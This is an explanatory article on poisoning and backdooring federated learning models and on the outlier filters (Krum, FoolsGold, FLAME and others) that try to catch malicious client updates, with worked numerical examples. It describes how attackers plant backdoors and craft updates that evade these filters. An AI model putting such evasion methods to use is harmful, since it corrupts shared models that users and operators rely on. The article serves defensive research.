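# Filtering poisoned client updates in federated learning: how outlier scores work and how they fail

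## Federated training and how one client can poison it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Each owner, or client, trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a new shared model and sends that out for further training. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and the standard algorithm, federated averaging. Its main examples came from phones, which hold typed messages and photographs that are useful for training keyboards and image models but often too private or too bulky to collect in a data centre. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists products that had adopted the method, including Google's Gboard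 keyboard and Apple's recognition of the phrase "Hey Siri", along with proposed uses in medicine, finance and manufacturing.

Because clients keep their data private, the server cannot inspect their examples or training, so it has no direct way to check whether a submission is honest. One response is to use a filter. The server gives each submission an outlier score, a number that measures how abnormal it looks, and removes or down-weights the most abnormal submissions before averaging.

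### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds, which Avent and colleagues divide into five steps. The server first selects clients; a phone might qualify only while it is charging, idle and on unmetered wi-fi. The server then sends these clients the current global model, meaning the values of all its parameters. Each client trains the model on its own data by stochastic gradient descent, a long series of small parameter changes that each reduce the error on a handful of examples. The server then collects the results and averages them, leaving out the slowest clients if necessary. Finally, it applies the average to the global model.

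Let $w_t$ be the global model at the start of round $t$, and $w^k$ the model that client $k$ has after its local training. The client's update is the difference $\Delta_k = w^k - w_t$, written as one long vector with an entry for every parameter. If $m$ clients take part, client $k$ holds $n_k$ examples and all of them together hold $n$, the new global model is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k .$$

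A client with 600 of the round's 1,000 examples therefore counts for 60% of the average. Many studies of poisoning instead give every client the same weight, $1/m$. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, does this, and so do the worked examples below. Some systems also multiply the average by a server learning rate, which sets how far the global model moves in one round.

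In each round of federated averaging, all clients start training from the same parameters. Without this common start, averaging the parameters of neural networks can fail. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on different small samples. When the models started from different random parameters, their average was a bad model. When they started from the same parameters, the average had a lower error on the full training set than either model. The common start also makes the clients' updates comparable with one another, which most filters depend on.

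Federations come in two main forms, cross-device and cross-silo. In a cross-device federation the clients are phones or other devices, possibly billions of them, and the server selects between 50 and 5,000 for each round, according to Avent and colleagues. Five per cent or more of those drop out before the round ends, and each phone will probably take part only once in training a given model. A cross-silo federation joins a few organisations, typically between 2 and 100, which have fixed identities and usually take part in every round. One malicious phone among thousands may achieve little, but one malicious hospital among ten supplies a tenth of every average. However, because the same ten hospitals take part in each round, the server can keep a record of how each behaves.

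### Clients whose data differ

Clients in federated learning collect their own data, and the data on a phone reflect one person's habits. Federated data are therefore almost always non-IID, meaning not independent and identically distributed. They would be IID if each client instead received a random sample from a shared pool of training examples.

Clients' data can differ in several ways. Avent and colleagues give kangaroos as an example of uneven labels, since pictures of them come from Australia or from zoos. The same label can also go with different inputs. In winter, for example, parked cars are covered in snow in some regions but not in others. People write the same words with different strokes, and two people who type the same words may want different next words. Clients also hold very different amounts of data. Most experiments imitate only uneven labels, which researchers can produce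 by dividing up an ordinary labelled data set. *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (Jimenez G., Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of difference and found that accuracy fell markedly with uneven labels and with data that vary with time or place, mainly when the differences were extreme.

Researchers usually divide the data among clients using the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of proportions that add up to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, used it to draw a separate mix of classes for each client, so that one client might receive 70% cats, 25% trucks and 5% frogs. A concentration parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven the mixes are. When $\alpha$ is very large, all clients have the same mix, and as it approaches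 zero, each client is left with a single class.

The Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ is commonly set to 0.5 or 0.1, and the probability that two random examples from the same client share a class shows how skewed the data is at each setting. With ten equally frequent classes, this probability is 10% under IID data. If the Dirichlet distribution has the parameter $\alpha$ for each class, the expected probability is $(\alpha+1)/(10\alpha+1)$, which is 25% at 0.5 and 55% at 0.1. A client's data is therefore about as varied at 0.5 as if it had four equally common classes, and less varied at 0.1 than if it had two.

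The same $\alpha$ means different things in different papers. Hsu and colleagues multiply $\alpha$ by each class's share of the whole, so with ten classes their 0.5 amounts to 0.05 per class, and the 25% becomes 70%. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (2021) and *FedLTLib* (2026) instead draw, for each class, the shares that go to the different clients, which also makes the clients unequal in size. Papers also disagree on which values count as severe. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) calls 0.5 severe, while *Beyond Non-IID* (2026) uses 0.1 for strong differences. Jimenez G. and colleagues used 0.03 for their extreme case, in which some clients lacked certain classes.

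These settings can decide whether a defence appears to work. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier of clothing images with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and protected it with a trimmed mean, which discards the largest and smallest values of each parameter before averaging. Lowering the Dirichlet parameter from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced accuracy from 88% to 86% without an attack, but from 80% to 59% under attack. They attribute this to honest updates lying further apart when the clients' data differ more, which makes a malicious update harder to distinguish from them. Yet about half of the 50 defence papers they surveyed used IID data.

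### What an attacker changes, and why

A malicious client can poison its data, for example by attaching wrong labels, and then train exactly as the server prescribes. It can also alter the update directly and send the server any vector. Avent and colleagues point out that poisoned data also lead to a changed update, so a defence that withstood every possible update would withstand poisoned data too.

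*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) presented directly altering updates as a new class of attack. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 attackers who altered their updates were enough to make the model give their chosen word half of the time. Attackers using poisoned data alone needed 400 participants to get the same result. However, *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) showed that in the worst case poisoned data can also reduce a neural network to chance level. Poisoned data may also be the more widespread danger, because an attacker who can influence only what a device records, and not its training software, may reach many more devices.

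Attackers also differ in their aims. Untargeted poisoning is meant to make the global model worse on all inputs. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that makes the model err only on inputs the attacker has chosen. In one example from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an image classifier labels cars with a racing stripe as birds and handles everything else normally. Other backdoors respond to a small pattern that the attacker adds to an image. The two aims can overlap, since an attack can spoil the model for a large minority of inputs, but the distinction matters a good deal for filtering because an untargeted attack has to degrade the whole model, while a backdoor only has to change its behaviour on the chosen inputs. Avent and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, backdoor updates looked and largely behaved like ordinary ones.

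Among the attacks that Zhang and colleagues collected, those that alter the update directly are mostly untargeted, while those that poison the training data mostly plant backdoors. Several of the backdoor attacks do both, training on poisoned data and then enlarging the resulting update before submitting it.

### Why the mean gives way

A malicious client can succeed by enlarging its update because a mean does not limit how much one client contributes. Suppose a model has a single parameter and a round has 100 clients, of which 99 send an update of 1. If the last client also sends 1, the mean is 1. If it sends −199, the sum is 99 − 199 = −100 and the mean is −1, so one client has reversed the step all the others agreed on. Adding clients does not prevent this, since one client among 1,000 can cause the same reversal by sending −1,999.

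*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that if the server sums updates using any fixed, non-zero weights, a single client that is free to send anything can make the weighted sum equal any vector it chooses. The proof assumes the attacker knows what every other client has sent. An attacker without that knowledge cannot hit an exact target, but it can still dominate the sum by sending a very large update.

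In practice, the damage depends on what the attacker sends. In the tests by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, one participant in one round was enough to install a backdoor that worked on all of the chosen inputs. Khan and colleagues found that the plain mean held up far better in a large language task with roughly 300,000 clients, 50 of them in each round. An untargeted attack designed to evade robust averages had no effect when fewer than 5% of the clients were malicious. That result covers one attack on one data set and does not contradict the proof, but it suggests that a small share of attackers is less of a concern in a very large federation when they target general accuracy and keep their updates within plausible bounds.

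A round with seven clients and a two-parameter model is small enough to work through by hand. Real updates are much longer. McMahan and colleagues' two digit-recognition networks had about 200,000 and 1.7 million parameters.

| Client | Update | Description |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.0) | honest |
| B | (0.9, 0.1) | honest |
| C | (1.1, −0.1) | honest |
| D | (1.0, 0.2) | honest |
| E | (0.2, 1.0) | honest, with unusual data |
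| F | (−6.0, 0.0) | malicious, crude |
| G | (0.8, −0.3) | malicious, careful |

The mean of the five honest updates is (0.84, 0.24), which is the step the server would take if it knew which clients were honest. The mean of all seven is (−0.14, 0.13), which points backwards along the first axis. F causes nearly all of the damage, because its −6.0 on that axis outweighs the other six clients' total of 5.0. Without F but with G, the mean would be (0.83, 0.15), which is close to the honest mean on the first axis and somewhat short of it on the second. G's update differs little from the honest ones, so it does little harm in a single round and is hard to notice. It is even closer to A, B, C and D than E is, so a server with only these numbers would rate the honest E as more unusual than G.

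### Where a filter sits

Blanchard and colleagues remark after their proof that the server could cancel the attack by giving the malicious client a weight of zero, but it would have to know which client is malicious. The server can use a filter to try to identify that client. Filtering happens in the fourth step of the round, after the updates arrive and before the server averages them. The server scores each update, applies a rule that turns the scores into exclusions or reduced weights, and averages what is left. If it removes F and G, it gets exactly the honest mean. This requires the server to see individual updates, which it can't do under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows it only their sum.

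A robust average instead replaces the mean with a statistic that a few extreme values cannot move far, without flagging any client. The coordinate-wise median, for instance, takes the middle value of each parameter separately. The first entries of the seven updates, sorted, are −6.0, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, so their median is 0.9. The median of the second entries is 0.0, so the result is (0.9, 0.0), a vector that no client sent. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest value of each parameter gives (0.78, 0.04). Both results point forwards again, so F has lost most of its influence, but E has lost its influence too. The honest mean has a second entry of 0.24, mostly because of E, while in both robust averages that entry is close to zero. A filter that removed F and G but kept E would preserve E's contribution.

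Papers differ on where to draw the line between filtering and robust aggregation. Khan and colleagues class the trimmed mean as a filter because it discards values, whereas Zhang and colleagues separate robust aggregation from outlier detection. The practical difference is that a filter classifies each client as suspect or not. The operator can then investigate a suspect or bar it from later rounds, and a researcher who knows which clients are malicious can count the filter's mistakes.

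Most methods of either type assume an honest majority: more than half of the updates in a round come from honest clients. The seven-client round meets this condition, with five honest clients and two malicious ones. In a cross-device federation, the condition applies to the clients the server draws for the round, so an unlucky draw can break it even when most of the population is honest.

A filter's false positive rate is the share of honest clients that it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate is the share of malicious clients that it misses. Suppose a filter removes E and F from the seven-client round, flagging one of the five honest clients and missing one of the two malicious ones. Its false positive rate is 20% and its false negative rate is 50%. Either rate can mislead on its own. Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector, which compares each client's update with a prediction based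 on earlier rounds, on handwritten characters grouped by writer. It flagged no clients, so its false positive rate was zero and its false negative rate was 100%.

Both rates count clients and ignore how much harm each one does. In the seven-client round, missing F reverses the training step and missing G barely shifts it, yet each counts as one false negative. Researchers therefore also test the finished model. Accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Researchers measure the damage from untargeted poisoning by how far accuracy falls below that of a model trained the same way without an attack. A model with a working backdoor can still have excellent accuracy, so for backdoors they measure the attack success rate, which is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer. A low attack success rate is evidence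 of a good defence only if accuracy remains high, because a model that the defence has ruined will also rarely give the attacker's answer.

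## Scores based on distance and size

A server can treat each update as a vector and measure its length or its distance from the others. These scores need only the current round's updates, with no test data or record of past behaviour. They are based on the assumption that honest updates cluster together. In *Backdoor attacks-resilient aggregation based on robust filtering of outliers in federated learning*, Rodríguez-Barroso, Martínez-Cámara and colleagues (2022) explicitly assume that clients' updates follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and that an outlier is likely to be an attacker.

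### Length compared with the median

The length of an update, or its norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An attacker who enlarges an update to dominate the mean also makes it unusually long, so the server can score each update by dividing its length by the median length in the round, which a minority of attackers cannot move far.

In the seven-client round, the median update length is 1.02. F's update has length 6.00, or 5.9 times the median, while the other six are between 0.84 and 1.08 times the median, so any reasonable cutoff removes only F. The update from E, the honest but unusual client, has exactly the median length, and the update from G, the careful attacker, is slightly shorter.

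Recent filters still use this idea. *PoCQ* (2026), a defence for federations in which clients check one another without a central server, computes the ratio separately for each weight matrix, a block of the model's parameters. Besides an upper bound, which catches added noise and enlarged updates, it sets a lower bound to catch free-riders, clients that skip the training and send back a slightly altered copy of the model. An update fails only if several matrices fall outside the bounds, because an honest client with unusual labels typically deviates in just one.

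A length test cannot detect a change that preserves the length. For example, the update (−1.0, 0.0) is the reverse of A's and has the same length. *TinyGuard* (2026) adds other measures of size, including the sum of the absolute entries and the largest single absolute entry. These can expose an update that concentrates its length in a few parameters, but they are also the same for A's update and its reverse. A length test does limit the damage. If no update may exceed twice the median length, one client among 100 can move the average by at most 2% of the median length in a round.

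### Distance from a robust centre

A client's distance from a central point depends on the direction of its update as well as its length. The mean is a poor centre. In the seven-client round, F pulls it so far back that E becomes the client closest to it. In *Automating Aggregation Strategy Selection in Federated Learning*, Pang, Ergetu and colleagues (2026) decided against measuring each client's distance from the newly averaged model, partly because averaging dilutes the differences between clients and makes that model a biased reference.

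*FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) scores each update by its squared distance from the coordinate-wise median and reduces the weight only of updates whose scores are well above the rest. If there are no such updates in a round, the result is identical to federated averaging.

The squared distance from the seven clients' median, (0.9, 0.0), is 0.10 for G, 1.49 for E and 47.61 for F. With Al-Masri's published settings, G would keep all its weight, while E and F would lose almost all of theirs. Unlike the length test, this score takes direction into account, but here doing so penalizes the wrong client.

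### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, scores an update by its distance from its nearest neighbours, so it doesn't need a central reference point. *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (2025) describes it as the rule that appears most often in work on Byzantine robustness, which is robustness to participants that may behave arbitrarily.

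Blanchard and colleagues developed Krum from two simpler ideas. The first is to choose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, which is always the update closest to the mean. This withstands a single attacker but not two, because one can move the mean far away while the other sends an update close to the new mean. The second is to examine every group of updates as large as the honest group and keep the most compact one. This resists distant attackers better but takes too long, because with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, there are more than $10^{20}$ such groups.

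Krum keeps the distances but ignores the remote updates. In the notation of this literature, $n$ is the number of clients in the round and $f$ is the number of malicious clients that the server prepares for. The score of client $i$ is

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$. A low score means that the update has close neighbours, and Krum outputs the update with the lowest score.

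For any honest client, at least $n-f-1$ of the other clients are also honest. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) explains that Krum uses one fewer neighbour, $n-f-2$, so that some honest update always lies at least as far away as every neighbour in the sum. Up to $f$ of these neighbours may still be malicious. The condition $2f+2<n$ ensures that at least one is honest, and it limits $f$ to 2 among seven clients, 3 among ten and 48 among 100.

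Computing the scores takes time of order $n^2(d+\log n)$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. For large models this is roughly $n^2 d$, because the server compares every pair of updates entry by entry. With 100 clients and the larger of McMahan and colleagues' digit-recognition networks, the server compares 4,950 pairs and computes about 8 billion squared differences per round, while a test of each update's length needs 170 million squares.

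With $n=7$ and $f=2$, each client's score uses its three nearest neighbours. A's nearest neighbours are B, C and D, at squared distances of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04, so A scores 0.08. E's are D, B and A, at squared distances of 1.28, 1.30 and 1.64.

| Client | Length ÷ median length | Squared distance from the median | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| B, honest | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
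| C, honest | 1.08 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| D, honest | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| E, honest, unusual data | 1.00 | 1.49 | 4.22 |
| F, malicious, crude | 5.88 | 47.61 | 133.39 |
| G, malicious, careful | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.43 |

Krum selects A's update and discards the other six. El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui note in *Fast and Secure Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (2019) that using a single update slows training because the server loses the noise reduction that averaging provides, which is most wasteful when there are no attackers. Multi-Krum instead averages a fixed number of the lowest-scoring updates. Blanchard and colleagues originally proposed choosing them one at a time and rescoring after each choice, but the usual version computes the scores once.

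A server that expects two attackers among seven clients might keep five updates. Multi-Krum then keeps A, B, C, D and G, admitting the careful attacker G and dropping the honest E. The average is (0.96, −0.02), at a distance of 0.29 from the honest mean of (0.84, 0.24). Keeping only three updates excludes both attackers, but also C and E, and the average, (0.97, 0.10), is 0.19 from the honest mean. The length test is the crudest of the three scores, but it does best here because it is the only one that keeps E. It removes only F, and the average of the remaining updates is 0.09 from the honest mean.

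### What the proofs guarantee

Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum's output points, on average, in roughly the same direction as the true gradient, which training needs to follow. The proof allows attackers to cooperate and to know every other client's submission. Krum may still select a malicious update, but only if that update scores at least as well as every honest one. Such an update must lie close to honest updates, and the proof uses this to bound its distance from the true gradient.

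The proof assumes that honest clients send independent estimates of the gradient, all drawn from the same distribution and correct on average. Non-IID data violate this assumption. The estimates must also be accurate. If $g$ is the true gradient and $\sigma$ the typical error per parameter, the condition is

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert ,$$

where $\eta$ is a factor that depends on the number of clients and attackers. For seven clients and two attackers it is about 7.3, so the total error of an honest estimate must stay below 14% of the gradient's length. For 100 clients and 20 attackers it is about 36, and the limit falls below 3%. Clients can reduce the error by using more examples for each estimate. Near the end of training, however, the gradient itself shrinks and the condition eventually fails. Blanchard and colleagues therefore proved only that training reaches a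 region where the gradient is small, and they acknowledge that attackers can exploit the noise there.

They left the single-scoring version of Multi-Krum as an open problem. El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui gave a proof that covers keeping up to $n-f-2$ updates, again assuming that the honest updates are identically distributed. In the seven-client round, the proof covers keeping up to three updates, though a server might prefer to keep five.

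Later work replaced the assumption about distributions with a bound that holds for any set of vectors. Under this bound, the squared distance between the output and the honest mean is at most $\kappa$ times the honest variance, which is the average squared distance of honest updates from their own mean. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proved this for a slightly modified Krum with $\kappa = 6(n-f)/(n-2f)$, which is 10 for seven clients and two attackers. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) extended the guarantee to Multi-Krum when it keeps up to $n-f$ updates. When it keeps the five best-scoring updates of seven, their results place the smallest valid $\kappa$ between 2.7 and 7.1.

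A bound of this kind loosens as the honest updates spread out. The honest variance in the seven-client round is 0.26, mostly because of E, so a $\kappa$ of 7.1 allows an error of up to 1.36. This is larger than the length of the honest mean, 0.87, so the theorem does not rule out a backward step. Multi-Krum's actual error is only 0.29.

Bareilles and colleagues also constructed a case in which the server steps backward. Suppose there are seven clients and one parameter. Two honest clients send −1, three honest clients send 0, and two attackers send slightly less than +1. The attackers are slightly closer to 0 than the two honest clients at −1, so Multi-Krum keeps the attackers and drops those two. The filtered average is almost +0.4, while the honest mean is −0.4, so the server moves the parameter in the wrong direction.

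### Room inside the honest spread

Distance becomes a weaker signal as models grow, because small differences add up over the parameters. If an honest update typically differs from the honest mean by $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters, its distance from that mean is about $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, or roughly $1{,}300\sigma$ for 1.7 million parameters. A malicious update could therefore differ from the honest mean by $1{,}300\sigma$ in one parameter, match it in all the others, and be no further from it than a typical honest update.

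*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) showed that an update with an extreme value in one parameter can pass a rule such as Krum, and proposed Bulyan as a remedy. Bulyan first selects updates with such a rule and then, for each parameter, averages only the values closest to the median, which leaves out the extreme value. It requires at least $4f+3$ clients to withstand $f$ attackers, so a federation of seven could withstand only one.

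An attacker can spread a harmful change thinly over many parameters, leaving no extreme value to remove. The change also barely affects the update's total distance from the centre, because lengths at right angles combine by Pythagoras's theorem. If the harmful shift is at right angles to the client's ordinary deviation and a quarter as long, it increases that distance by only 3%. Differences in the clients' data can easily hide such an increase.

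These shifts can still do harm because they don't have to cancel out. Suppose a round has 80 honest and 20 malicious clients, all at the same distance $R$ from the honest mean, so that no malicious update looks more extreme than an honest one. If the honest deviations are independent, they largely cancel and move the average by only about $0.09R$. If the malicious deviations all point the same way, they move it by $0.2R$. They can push the average in that same direction again in the next round, when the honest deviations point elsewhere.

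*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that small changes to many parameters can get past Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan in practice. With 20% of the participants malicious, the attack reduced the accuracy of a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, by 50%. A variant planted backdoors without reducing ordinary accuracy. These experiments used IID data, the easiest case for a filter.

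The result also weakens a defence of Krum based on how much computation an attack would need. El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui argued that to find the most harmful update that Krum will accept, an attacker must collect all the honest updates and solve a large optimisation problem, which they estimated would take $10^{20}$ operations per step for 100 clients and a billion parameters. But Baruch and colleagues' attackers did not need the most harmful update or access to honest clients' submissions.

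The Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks in Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's *Manipulating the Byzantine* use the distances between honest updates to limit how far a poisoned update lies from them. A Min-Max update is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. A Min-Sum update has a total squared distance to the honest updates no larger than the largest such total for any honest update. Any cutoff on these measures that accepts every honest client therefore accepts the attacker too.

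An attacker who can evade a distance score cannot necessarily control the model, and how much harm the attacker can do depends on the federation. *FedReview* (2024) found both attacks ineffective in its tests, even with no defence in place. In its experiments on shopping records and handwritten characters, the changes that would evade a distance score were too small to cancel honest clients' progress. Earlier studies had mostly applied the attacks to single gradients or to updates from a few training steps.

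A filter can also make the model less accurate than plain averaging would. Al-Masri tested Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10 with unevenly distributed data and three malicious clients out of ten. Under large random noise, Multi-Krum reached 73% accuracy and plain averaging 9%. Under a small attack modelled on *A Little Is Enough*, Multi-Krum reached only 39% and plain averaging 68%, even though Al-Masri had set Multi-Krum to the correct number of attackers. Multi-Krum probably lost some of that accuracy by removing honest clients with unusual data, since their updates are farther from their neighbours than the attackers' updates are.

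Al-Masri argues that the room left to attackers is tolerable, because an attacker who stays within the honest spread can have no more influence than an atypical honest client. This is reasonable for a single attacker but less reassuring for several who push in the same direction round after round. Al-Masri leaves cooperating attackers to future work.

### Why the signal fades over rounds

Pang and colleagues built a module to find outlying clients at the start of training, as part of a system that chooses an averaging method automatically. After the second round of federated averaging, the server measures the distance between each pair of clients' models in every layer and adds up the results. A client's score is its average distance from all the others. Since every client started the round from the same global model, the distance between two clients' models equals the distance between their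 updates.

Random variation can make an ordinary client look distant once, so the module repeats the two rounds several times. It marks a client as an outlier if its score reaches the 90th percentile in at least four repetitions. Because this rule uses the clients' ranking, it doesn't need a fixed distance threshold that works for every data set.

Pang and colleagues tested the module with five repetitions on a model that classified machine bearings as healthy or faulty from vibration readings. A client with all its labels flipped exceeded the threshold in 5 of 5 repetitions, and one with corrupted readings and labels in 4 of 5. Clients with random label errors exceeded it in at most 3 of 5, so the module did not mark them. When the clients only had uneven labels or differing readings, none exceeded the threshold more than twice.

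The separation is encouraging, but some client always ranks highest, even in a healthy federation. If four ordinary clients were equally likely to rank highest each time, there would be a 6% chance that the same one did so at least four times in five. The tests also used damaged data, not updates designed to stay within the spread of honest updates. An early check would also miss an attacker that behaves normally for two rounds.

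Pang and colleagues chose the second round because the first still contains noise from the model's random starting values, and the differences between clients become less clear in later rounds. In their example, the client with flipped labels was far from the others in the second round and then moved closer. They attribute this to the averaging, which makes the clients' models more alike from round to round. A poisoned client can therefore become harder to find partly because the global model already includes some of the client's earlier updates.

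The fading does not occur with every kind of distance. *Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence* (2026) compares the internal values that the clients' models compute from inputs, rather than the models' parameters. In a test with ten clients, the one with noisy, rotated or blurred images kept a clearly higher score throughout training, while the others' scores settled down.

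## Scores based on direction and similarity

An attacker who multiplies every entry of an update by ten changes its length but not its direction. Many filters therefore score direction by itself, using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_j)=\frac{\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_j}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_j\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two updates point in the same direction, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, prefer it to distance for two reasons. Attackers can freely change the length of their updates, but changing the direction of a poisoned update makes it less effective. Honest updates also differ in length for harmless reasons, such as the client's learning rate.

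In the seven-client round, the server can score each update by its cosine similarity to the coordinate-wise median, (0.9, 0.0). F, the crude attacker, scores −1.00, and would score the same if it shrank its update to (−1.0, 0.0) to pass a length test. However, an update of (6.0, 0.0) would score 1.00 and still dominate the mean, so filters based on direction usually limit length as well. E, the honest client with unusual data, scores 0.20, while G, the careful attacker, scores 0.94, so any cutoff that admits E also admits G.

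A server can also compare clients' updates with one another, but similarity can be taken as a sign of either attack or honesty. Fung and colleagues' filter, FoolsGold, treats updates that are too alike as the work of one attacker with many accounts. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) instead assumes that the majority is honest and treats an update that points away from it as suspect.

### FoolsGold and updates that are too alike

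Security researchers call an attacker's multiple accounts sybils. In one experiment by Fung and colleagues, ten honest clients each held images of a single handwritten digit, and two sybils held 1s labelled as 7s. Without a defence, the finished model classified 96% of 1s as 7s. FoolsGold assumes that honest clients have different data and so send different updates, while sybils share a goal and send similar ones. It does not assume an honest majority, because an attacker may be able to create unlimited accounts.

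The server first sums each client's updates so far. Two sybils can look different in a single round because each trains on a few random examples, but much of this noise cancels in the totals. The server then computes the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ between the totals of each pair of clients and records each client's highest similarity to any other client, $v_i$. In deep networks, it compares only the output layer.

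An honest client may resemble the sybils by accident, especially if it holds data from the class they are attacking. FoolsGold therefore has a pardoning step: if $v_j$ is greater than $v_i$, the server multiplies client $i$'s similarity to client $j$ by $v_i/v_j$. It then computes a weight for each client,

$$\alpha_i = 1-\max_j c_{ij},$$

and divides all the weights by the largest, so that at least one client keeps its full weight. The last step pushes the weights towards 0 or 1 by replacing each with $\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}+0.5\right)$ and cutting off the result at those limits. With $\kappa=1$, the value in the experiments, every weight below 0.38 becomes 0 and every weight above 0.62 becomes 1.

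Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, an honest client has a similarity of 0.50 to both, and another honest client resembles nobody. Pardoning reduces the 0.50 to 0.26, which raises the first honest client's final weight from 0.5 to 1. Both sybils get a weight of 0.

Fung and colleagues found that FoolsGold stopped 990 sybils from overpowering ten honest clients, whereas Multi-Krum failed once sybils made up more than about a third of the clients. FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, because there were no other attackers' updates for its updates to resemble. Fung and colleagues suggest combining FoolsGold with a filter such as Multi-Krum, and in their test the combination stopped a lone attacker and a group of five sybils at the same time.

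Honest clients with similar data are a more serious difficulty. The table applies FoolsGold's formulas to the seven-client round.

| Client | Cosine similarity to the median | Highest similarity to another client | FoolsGold weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B, honest | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0 |
| C, honest | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| D, honest | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0 |
| E, honest, unusual data | 0.20 | 0.38 | 1 |
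| F, malicious, crude | −1.00 | −0.20 | 1 |
| G, malicious, careful | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0 |

FoolsGold keeps E, which most other filters would drop, but it also keeps F and discards the four honest clients that agree. The test is harsh, because Fung and colleagues expect another defence to handle oversized updates, and totals over many rounds can differ more clearly than two-parameter updates from one round. It still shows how much FoolsGold depends on honest clients' updates differing from one another.

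Fung and colleagues tested this dependence by varying how much data the clients shared, from one class each to an even mix of all classes. With ten honest clients and five sybils, the attack success rate stayed below 1% on both digits and faces. They argue that the randomness of training keeps honest clients apart even when their data are alike. But the attack success rate does not measure how many honest clients lost their weight, and other researchers got worse results. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, FoolsGold identified the attackers perfectly when each client held one Reddit user's posts, but on CIFAR-10 photographs it left the attack success rate at 100% and reduced accuracy to 52%.

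*Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) also tested FoolsGold on CIFAR-10, with 20 clients and IID data. A simple backdoor succeeded on 69% of the chosen inputs, about as often as with no defence. Neurotoxin, an attack that confines every attacker's changes to the same subset of parameters, succeeded on only 3%. The paper attributes the difference to Neurotoxin making the malicious updates more alike.

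An attacker who knows about FoolsGold can make its sybils' updates differ in ways that cancel out in the sum. This lowers their similarity without weakening the attack, because the average depends only on the sum of the updates. Fung and colleagues made this evasion harder by comparing only the parameters with the most influence on the model's predictions. On digits, using fewer than 10% of the parameters prevented the evasion, but at about 1% honest clients began to look like colluders too. An attacker can also avoid detection by having each sybil send poison only some of the time, but then needs many more sybils to have the same effect.

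Like Krum, FoolsGold compares every pair of clients, which takes a lot of computation in large federations. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) notes that the server also needs memory to store the clients' models.

### FLAME and updates that leave the majority

FLAME combines a filter with two steps that reduce the effect of whatever the filter misses. In each round, the server

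1. computes the cosine distance, one minus the cosine similarity, between every pair of clients' models;
2. looks for one dense cluster containing at least $n/2+1$ of the $n$ models, and discards every model outside it;
3. shortens any remaining update that is longer than the median;
4. averages the remaining updates and adds random noise to the new global model.

For the second step, Nguyen and colleagues use HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that adapts to the density of the data. It links the models into a tree with the smallest possible total distance, then merges them into groups, starting with the shortest link. Only groups that contain a majority can count as clusters, and the algorithm picks the one with the most even density. Two separate groups cannot both contain a majority, so the server never has to determine which of two clusters is malicious. Earlier filters divided the clients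 into two groups and removed the smaller one, which discards many honest clients when there is no attack. An attacker could also send some very different decoy models that would form one group, leaving the poisoned models in the other with the honest ones.

In the seven-client round, a cluster needs at least four members. If the server clusters the updates by cosine distance, A, B, C and D join first, at distances below 0.01. G can join at 0.04, E at 0.62 and F at 1.20. A cluster that includes E would therefore also include G.

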